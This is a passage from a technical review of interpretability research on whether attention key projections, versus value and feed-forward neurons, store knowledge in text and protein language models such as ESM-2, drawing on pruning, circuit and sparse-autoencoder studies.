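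Removing neurons that don't seem to contain the answer can be almost as damaging as removing those that do. The results also suggest that information passes from early feed-forward neurons to attention and then to later feed-forward neurons, which is roughly compatible with Meng and colleagues' causal tracing. An attention neuron might make the model more likely to answer "German" because its value projection has read something that a feed-forward block wrote several layers earlier. Attention would then get the score for the answer even if the feed-forward weights had supplied it.

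Some attention heads appear to specialise in certain answers. In Llama-7B, removing the 1 per cent of heads ranked highest for months cut the probability of month answers by 66 per cent, and removing the 1 per cent ranked highest for numbers cut the probability of number answers by 31 per cent. Removing either set changed the probability of the other kind of answer by less than 10 per cent. This is a double dissociation between whole heads, so it doesn't separate the effect of keys from that of queries and values.

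### Losing a skill without losing the rest

A different way to compare the blocks is to ask how cleanly a skill can be removed. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove the ability to predict computer code while preserving the ability to predict other text. They scored each neuron by its importance for the skill they wanted to remove, divided by its importance for the text they wanted to protect:

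$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I(\text{code}, n)}{I(\text{other text}, n) + \epsilon}$$

In the main results, $I$ is the average absolute activation, and $\epsilon$ is a constant that prevents division by zero. Unlike the mean-activation score in the enzyme study, this ratio isn't high just because a neuron's output is large everywhere. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten makes both averages ten times larger, so the score hardly changes.

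They removed 2 per cent of the neurons in one block, recalculated the scores and repeated this until none were left. At each step they compared the loss of accuracy on code with the loss on other text. The table gives the largest gap between the two losses:

| Neurons removed | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
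| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

A larger gap means pruning removed the skill more selectively. Pruning the feed-forward block produced a larger gap than pruning attention in three of the four models. In Pythia the two were about equal, with attention very slightly ahead, although the paper's text describes feed-forward pruning as marginally more effective.

Pochinkov and Schoots point out that OPT and Galactica, unlike Pythia, were trained with dropout. They suggest that dropout in the feed-forward block makes its neurons more specialised. RoBERTa was also trained with dropout, so the results fit this explanation, but the models differ in other ways too. If this explanation is right, the advantage of feed-forward neurons may come partly from a training choice rather than from a division of labour common to all transformers.

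The attention neurons in this comparison were again on the value side, and the researchers did not prune queries or keys. They considered value neurons and "pre-out" neurons, which are the same coordinates after attention has averaged them over tokens. Pruning either kind gave almost identical results, so they used pre-out neurons for simplicity. To delete one, they removed its value weights, bias and output weights.

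A side experiment by Pochinkov and Schoots bears on whether individual value neurons are natural units. In OPT and Galactica, no non-linear function acts between a head's values and its output matrix, so the axes of the value coordinates can be changed without changing what the head does. Pochinkov and Schoots changed them with a standard matrix decomposition, and accuracy on code in OPT-1.3B stayed essentially the same, going from 70.457 to 70.456 per cent. Selective pruning worked no better with the new axes, and possibly slightly worse. If each original value neuron had stood for a distinct piece of the skill, mixing them should have made pruning clearly less selective.

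Whole heads did even worse than attention neurons. In a separate test with 20 pruning steps and a more lenient accuracy measure, the largest gap in OPT-1.3B was 65.6 for feed-forward neurons, 37.6 for attention neurons and 15.1 for whole heads.

These results measure how separable a skill is, not how much of it each block holds. Suppose attention carries information that both code and ordinary text need. Pruning attention would then hurt both, so the gap between them would stay small even if attention were essential for code. Predicting code also depends on recognising its format, and the researchers do not settle whether pruning removed that ability or knowledge of programming.

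### Knowledge in the prompt and knowledge in the weights

Jin and colleagues disrupted the large entries in queries and keys and found that these entries mattered more for using the prompt than for recalling stored facts. The pattern of large entries appears in queries and keys from the first layers, but not in values. Models also perform markedly worse on tasks that require a rich understanding of context when their numbers are compressed without protecting these entries.

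If key projections were the main store of facts, we would expect the opposite result, with factual recall suffering most. But the test covered only the largest entries and did not separate keys from queries. Smaller key coordinates could still help with recall.

The distinction is harder to apply to enzyme classification. The model gets the protein's sequence from its prompt and the association between a motif and hydrolases from its weights, and it needs both to classify the enzyme. Keys could therefore matter for this task because they help the model read the sequence, while the knowledge of what a motif implies is stored elsewhere.

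A more recent comparison also connects attention with the use of context. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models, each on English and one of 15 other languages. They then placed a translation before an English sentence to see how it affected the models' choice between grammatical and ungrammatical versions of that sentence. Using pairs of these versions, they selected the 5 per cent of neurons in each component that responded most selectively to correct grammar.

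Zeroing these neurons lowered accuracy by up to 3 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent for random neurons. Issam and colleagues conclude that attention units in the deep layers, rather than feed-forward units, control how the translation influences the model's choice. Their finding concerns grammar and information in the prompt, so it doesn't show where the model stores facts.

The method also can't rank the components by how many grammar neurons they contain, because it takes 5 per cent of the neurons from each. It is unclear whether keys were included. The description lists query, key, value and output projections, but the stated total of 3,223 neurons is the sum for queries, values, outputs and the feed-forward block. With keys, the total would be about 3,686.

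### Key weights on their own

None of these results shows that keys in particular store knowledge. The two neuron-level comparisons of attention with the feed-forward block used value neurons to represent attention. Jin and colleagues' result concerns queries and keys together. The masks for GPT-2 could remove key weights separately from query and value weights, but they removed value weights more often.

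Edits to attention weights don't show that the keys hold knowledge either. Editing the key weights alone could change a fact only indirectly, by shifting attention between tokens. It can't add "Rome" to what the head passes on about the Eiffel Tower unless the values already carry something that later layers can turn into "Rome". Editing the value or output weights can add the new content directly. So if an edit changes queries, keys and values together, its success gives no particular reason to attribute the change to the keys.

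The masks and the enzyme study may be compatible, even though their results for values are opposite. Bayazit and colleagues penalised any mask that disturbed other facts or ordinary text. Changing a key shifts attention between tokens, which can alter every coordinate that the head passes on, while changing one value neuron alters only one of those coordinates. The penalty could therefore make a mask less likely to select keys, even if the model depends on them heavily.

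Nori and colleagues applied no such penalty, and they averaged their scores over all the test proteins, which favoured neurons that the whole classification relied on. Neurons in the key projections might score well under that procedure and badly under one designed to find particular facts, because they are useful for almost everything the model does.

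## What key vectors respond to in protein language models

The motif hypothesis of Nori and colleagues combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that key vectors encode motifs, so a token's key changes when the token belongs to a motif. The second is that the key projection's weights store the model's knowledge of those motifs. A key vector is the hidden state multiplied by the key weights, so any motif information in it must already be in the hidden state. The weights only determine which parts of the hidden state reach the key.

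A formula in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) helps to separate the two. Suppose a sparse autoencoder describes each hidden state as a combination of features. Let $z_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ at the token that supplies the query, and $z'_j$ the strength of feature $j$ at the token that supplies the key. Leaving out biases, normalisation and the rotary step, a head's score is

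$$s = \sum_i \sum_j z_i\, z'_j\, s_{ij}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $q_i$ is the query that feature $i$ would produce alone and $k_j$ is the key that feature $j$ would produce alone. The strengths change with every protein, but training has fixed the numbers $s_{ij}$. They specify how strongly a token with feature $i$ attends to a token with feature $j$, and the query and key weights determine them jointly.

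In the invented histidine example, $z'_j$ is high because earlier layers have detected the motif, and $s_{ij}$ is high because the start marker attends to tokens that end the motif. Neither number links the motif to hydrolases, so that link has to come from the value or from later layers.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces a similar division of labour between keys and values in a text model. At one token, features for "large" and "opposite" shape the key and draw attention from a later token. The heads' value and output weights then turn the representation of "large" into one of "small". *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) also points out that the features that most affect a head's output need not be the ones that determine its attention.

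### A key that barely changes

Jedryszek and Crook examined the keys in the enzyme study's model most closely, in their work on the methionine prediction. They masked the first position of 63 sequences, including shuffled proteins and random strings of amino acids. The model's top prediction was methionine in 57 of them. The other six were chains of a single repeated amino acid, and methionine ranked second in each. The model therefore predicts methionine at the first position almost regardless of the rest of the sequence.

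Zeroing all of layer six's attention at the masked position broke the prediction in 91 per cent of sequences. Most of that effect came from the head that reads the start marker. The full results for this head and its partner in layer one show how they work together:

| What was working at the masked position | Methionine predicted (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Layer-one head alone | 50 |
| Layer-six head alone | 5 |
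| Both outputs added, without the layer-one head feeding the layer-six head | 15 |
| Both heads, with the layer-one head feeding the layer-six head | 100 |

The difference between the last two rows shows that the layer-six head depends on the query that the layer-one head helps to build, so the heads don't simply add two pieces of evidence.

Measurements confirm that the query depends on position much more than the key does. The length of the start marker's key varied by only 2 to 7 per cent between runs with the mask at the first position and runs with it further along. In the fastest rotary pair, the query's length fell from 1.14 to 0.15 when the mask moved to an internal position, and its alignment with the key fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero.

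Jedryszek and Crook also tested the query's content and rotation separately. With the mask at an internal position, they gave the layer-six head the content of a first-position query but left the rotation unchanged, and the model predicted methionine in 34 per cent of cases. It did so in 1 per cent of cases when they changed only the rotation to that of the first position, and in 93 per cent when they changed both.

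The information about methionine itself reaches the output through the values. The model still predicted methionine in 82.5 per cent of cases when the researchers zeroed the start marker's values in the circuit's earlier heads, but in only 1.8 per cent when they also zeroed those values in the layer-six head. That head's output also pointed more strongly towards methionine than towards any other amino acid.

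The early feed-forward blocks, which shape the start marker's key and value, also matter at the masked position. In the reduced circuit, the prediction failed completely unless these blocks were working at both positions.

This circuit illustrates how a key can be important without encoding the knowledge that depends on it. Zeroing all the key neurons in the layer-six head would probably ruin the prediction, although they mainly make the start marker easy to find. The match between query and key also doesn't depend on just one or two neurons, since the fastest rotary pair supplies 32 per cent of the score and each of the other seven supplies between 5 and 16 per cent.

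A fixed key can easily support a rule about position, because the start marker is always in the same place. A motif can occur almost anywhere in a protein, so attention can find it only if the queries or keys carry information about the sequence. The methionine circuit shows that important keys need not encode motifs, but other keys may still do so.

The model also has circuits that respond to the surrounding amino acids. When Jedryszek and Crook isolated the methionine circuit, it predicted methionine at 41 per cent of internal positions, compared with none in the full model. Other circuits normally override it there, but the researchers didn't identify them. Those circuits would be a better place to look for keys that respond to motifs.

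### Keys that depend on neighbouring amino acids

Many proteins contain two copies of the same segment, often with some differences that accumulated through evolution. If one amino acid is masked, a model can recover it from the other copy. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how two newer protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, do this. Both models were right at least 99 per cent of the time when the copies were identical, and about 79 and 80 per cent of the time, respectively, on natural repeats in which up to half the amino acids differed.

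The researchers replaced every amino acid in the unmasked copy with a similar one and used a form of integrated gradients to estimate which components' responses mattered. In ESM-3, 149 of the 1,152 attention heads were consistently important. Of these, 99 mostly attended to tokens at a fixed distance and 43 favoured particular amino acids. The remaining seven were induction heads, which attend from the masked position to the matching position in the unmasked copy and reproduce its amino acid.

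To find the right position, an induction head must match its query and key on the amino acids around each position, because the masked token doesn't identify the missing one. The key of a single amino acid therefore has to encode something about its neighbours, as the motif hypothesis requires.

But this ability doesn't depend on stored knowledge of the repeated segment. Pomerants and colleagues also tested ESM-3 on random sequences containing two copies of a random segment 10 to 30 amino acids long, and it was right 99.8 per cent of the time. Training is very unlikely to have stored those segments in the key projection's weights, so the keys must encode a pattern that earlier layers assembled from the input sequence. A key that identifies a familiar enzyme motif might work in the same way.

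Recognising approximate repeats requires some biological knowledge, such as which amino acids commonly replace each other. Pomerants and colleagues found feed-forward neurons that respond to groups of such interchangeable amino acids, and others that respond to a single amino acid. The circuit kept almost all of its performance with its attention heads and only about 3 per cent of the neurons in each of its feed-forward blocks.

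The comparison is one-sided because the researchers examined individual neurons only in the feed-forward blocks, so they would have missed similar detectors in the key projections. The 43 heads that favour particular amino acids suggest that such detectors may exist. If tokens throughout a protein attend to the same few amino acids, the keys of those amino acids must be distinctive. But recognising an amino acid is much simpler than recognising a motif, and a key projection can do it without information about neighbouring amino acids.

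### Attention to contacts and binding sites

In *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), Vig, Madani and colleagues looked for heads that attend to biologically important places. They ran 5,000 protein sequences through each of five older models and counted only attention weights above 0.3. In TapeBert, one head directed 45 per cent of its counted attention to contacts, which are pairs of amino acids that touch in the folded protein but lie apart in the chain. Only 1.3 per cent of all pairs are contacts. Another head directed about 48 per cent to binding sites, where the protein attaches to other molecules, although these make up 4.8 per cent of positions.

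Contacts are a property of pairs of tokens, so this result doesn't separate the key's role from the query's. Binding sites are better evidence about keys, because being a binding site is a property of the token that receives the attention. A query is compared with every key in the protein, and it can favour the binding sites only if their keys differ from the rest. In a single protein, that difference could come from position alone, but this is unlikely across thousands of proteins.

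The keys may still encode something simpler than function. Some amino acids occur in binding sites much more often than others, and Vig and colleagues also found heads that specialise in particular amino acids. A head that mostly attended to histidine could exceed the 4.8 per cent background rate without recognising any binding site. A stronger control would compare attention to histidines inside and outside binding sites, and do the same for each amino acid the head favours.

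One head directed 64 per cent of its attention to positions that cells chemically modify after making the protein, compared with a background rate of 0.8 per cent. This is harder to explain by amino-acid identity alone. If every modified position contained the same amino acid, and that amino acid made up 2 per cent of the protein, a head that attended equally to all its occurrences would direct only 40 per cent of its attention to modified positions.

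Vig and colleagues describe their analysis as purely associative, so it doesn't establish that the models use this attention to make predictions. Hunklinger and Ferruz make the same point about protein models generally. They also describe work that used attention in ESM-2 to predict allosteric sites, places where binding can affect a distant active site. A useful prediction of this kind shows that the attention weights contain the information, but the model may not need it for its own task.

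Vig and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict contacts from TapeBert's hidden states and attention weights at each layer. The hidden states gained information about contacts gradually over many layers, whereas the attention weights mainly contained it in the last one or two. The queries and keys in those last layers therefore seem to use information that earlier layers have built up.

### Motif knowledge in the model as a whole

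There is good evidence that ESM-2 learns about motifs, though the evidence doesn't link this knowledge to the key projections. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) asked whether ESM-2 predicts contacts because it has learned the physics of folding, memorised whole protein families, or learned which short segments tend to touch.

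The first test used 18 natural protein variants that lacked part of a folded domain. ESMFold, which predicts structures from ESM-2's hidden states, generally gave the remaining part the shape it has in the full protein. This often left water-repellent patches exposed that the missing part would have covered, so the real protein would probably not fold that way. The error suggests that the model relies more on familiar sequences than on physics. AlphaFold2, which uses an explicit set of related sequences, had the same error.

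To test whether a protein language model relies on whole families or short segments, Zhang and colleagues masked all of a protein except two segments of 11 amino acids that touch when it folds. They then gradually revealed the amino acids next to each segment. For segments fairly close together in the chain, revealing about 16 amino acids on each side was enough to recover half of the contacts. Revealing neighboring amino acids was roughly three times as effective as revealing them at random. Segments further apart needed 22 to 30.

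ESM-2 often recovered contacts suddenly. In a starch-binding protein, it missed one contact when given 13 neighbouring amino acids on each side, but recovered it fully when given 14. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 stores statistics about pairs of interacting motifs, although they don't entirely rule out knowledge of complete folds.

The contact predictor in these tests takes ESM-2's attention maps as input, so some queries and keys must reflect these pairs of motifs. The sudden recovery suggests that the key projection doesn't recognize the motifs alone. Because a key neuron has no threshold, the jump must come from a non-linear step, such as an earlier feed-forward block, softmax or the contact predictor itself.

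Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many parameters it would take to store the statistics. They assumed 20,000 protein families with an average length of 256 amino acids, and 400 possible amino acid combinations for each pair of positions. Storing every pair would take 261 billion parameters. If each position interacted with only four others, it would take about 4 billion, close to the size beyond which ESM-2 models improve little.

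If that estimate is right, the key projections are too small to hold the statistics by themselves. They have about a twelfth of the weights in ESM-2's layers, or some 250 million in the 3-billion-parameter model. But the estimate is crude, and motifs shared between families could reduce it considerably. Zhang and colleagues found that larger ESM-2 models agreed better with statistics calculated directly from related proteins, though the improvement leveled off at 150 million parameters. The enzyme study's 8-million-parameter model is therefore probably a poor place to look for detailed knowledge of motifs.

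Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ProtLingo*, describe ordinary protein models as storing recurring patterns implicitly across shared weights. They gave ESM-2 an explicit memory table for these patterns, addressed by the hidden states of three neighbouring amino acids. They report that the table and additional feed-forward capacity each improved the model's performance. Because the table was added to the model, these results don't show where the original ESM-2 stores such patterns.

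### Enzyme classes from hidden-state features

For enzymes in particular, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, used features from a 6-billion-parameter relative of ESM-2. A sparse autoencoder had divided the hidden states at layer 60 into 16,384 features. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on these features to sort 4,868 microbial enzymes into 161 subclasses, holding back a fifth of the enzymes for testing:

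| Method | Correct subclass (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Which strings of three amino acids occur | 57.3 |
| Most similar known protein, found with BLASTp | 80.5 |
| Which features are most active | 78.9 |
| Feature strengths | 83.4 |
| Both kinds of feature information | 85.6 |

BLASTp, a standard search tool for related proteins, found no match for 123 of the 974 test enzymes. Assuming those were counted as errors, it was right about 92 per cent of the time when it did find a match. Much of this task can therefore be solved by recognising related proteins, without understanding what makes an enzyme work.

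A harder test left out an entire subclass during training, and the classifier then had to predict its main class. This newer scheme has seven main classes, including an added one for enzymes that move substances across membranes. The classifier was right 47.7 per cent of the time using the features, compared with 26.6 per cent using strings of three amino acids and 14.3 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy was highest for hydrolases, at 68.3 per cent, and lowest for isomerases, at 22.6 per cent.

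Some of the most informative features had descriptions that make biological sense. GPT-5 described the best feature for hydrolases as the arrangement of catalytic amino acids found in a common hydrolase fold, and the best one for transferases as a phosphate-binding motif. These descriptions are interpretations rather than direct measurements of what the features do.

The results support the premise that protein models represent motifs and other features relevant to enzyme classes. But the results come from hidden states in a model about 800 times as large as ESM-2 8M. Key projections could use such features, but so could query projections, value projections and feed-forward blocks.

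Single features were also weak predictors. Hu and colleagues measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the best hydrolase feature it was 0.025, less than 5 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme in the dataset was a hydrolase. The classifier's accuracy came from combining many features, so we shouldn't expect a key neuron to determine the enzyme class even if it matched one of them perfectly.

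### Does each feature have its own key neuron?

A head could specialise in certain features without having a separate key neuron for each. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding the directions in query and key space that a head uses for a chosen feature.

For each query $q$, the method takes two keys. One, $k^+$, comes from a token that matches the query on the feature, and the other, $k^-$, comes from a token that doesn't. The two tokens are otherwise alike. The method multiplies every query coordinate by every key coordinate, averages the results over many examples, and subtracts:

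$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q^{\top}k^+] - \mathbb{E}[q^{\top}k^-]$$

Anything unrelated to the feature should cancel out. A standard matrix decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the number of directions the feature occupies and identifies them in both the queries and the keys.

Lee and colleagues tested this on small attention heads trained to find the right token among 16 by matching two hidden variables. When they swapped the parts of two keys that lay in the directions recovered for both variables, all the attention moved from the original token to the other one. Swapping the parts that lay in the same number of random directions had a much smaller effect. This is causal evidence that heads can use identifiable parts of the key space for particular features.

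However, each of those directions can combine many key neurons, and it affects attention only together with a matching direction in the queries. The tests are therefore evidence for specialised features in query-key space, but not for specialised key neurons.

In these tests, a head represented the two variables separately unless together they needed more dimensions than it had, in which case it represented them in superposition. Some of the test heads had 16 dimensions, the same as the heads in ESM-2 8M. A head of that size can't give separate directions to more than 16 independent features.

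Sparse autoencoders for ESM-2 8M have produced 10,240 features per layer, which makes about 105 million possible pairs of a query feature and a key feature. One attention head has only 10,240 query and key weights ($2 \times 320 \times 16$), so it can't set each pair's contribution to the attention score independently. Many pairs may never matter, since most features are inactive at any given token. When several pairs do matter, they will often have to share key neurons.

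Lee and colleagues applied the method to two text models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, and found directions for categories of items. They caution that the user has to define the feature in advance, and that the model may divide information differently from the user. In the small heads with enough room, for example, the model split each variable into several independent parts. Similarly, a biologist might see a motif as one pattern, but a protein model might use separate features for its amino acids, spacing and surroundings.

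### Are keys more compressed?

Since queries and values are as short as keys in each head, the compression argument works only if keys use their coordinates more fully.

In text models, keys vary mostly along fewer directions than they have coordinates. Singhania, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Loki*, measured the keys of 11 models, most of which had 128 coordinates per head. For the 128-coordinate keys, about 80 directions on average accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, compared with 116 if the variation had been spread evenly. The number was even lower in the early layers of most models, and the rotary step usually increased it.

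Loki uses this pattern to make attention faster. It uses the 25 to 50 per cent of key directions with the most variation to estimate which tokens are most relevant, then calculates exact scores only for those. In one setting, accuracy fell by an average of 6.8 per cent across eight models and six benchmarks. The most variable directions are therefore usually enough to find the important tokens. This would be surprising if every direction held essential information.

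A direction in which keys vary little can still strongly affect the attention score if the queries are large in that direction. Singhania and colleagues' analysis covers only keys, so it can't show whether keys are more or less compressed than queries and values. Protein models with 16 coordinates per head may also have much less unused capacity than text models with 128.

A head's keys can vary along only a few directions and still depend on many key neurons. If the keys all lie along one line, they use only one dimension, but that line can involve all 16 neurons equally. One neuron carries the whole signal only if the line runs along a single coordinate.
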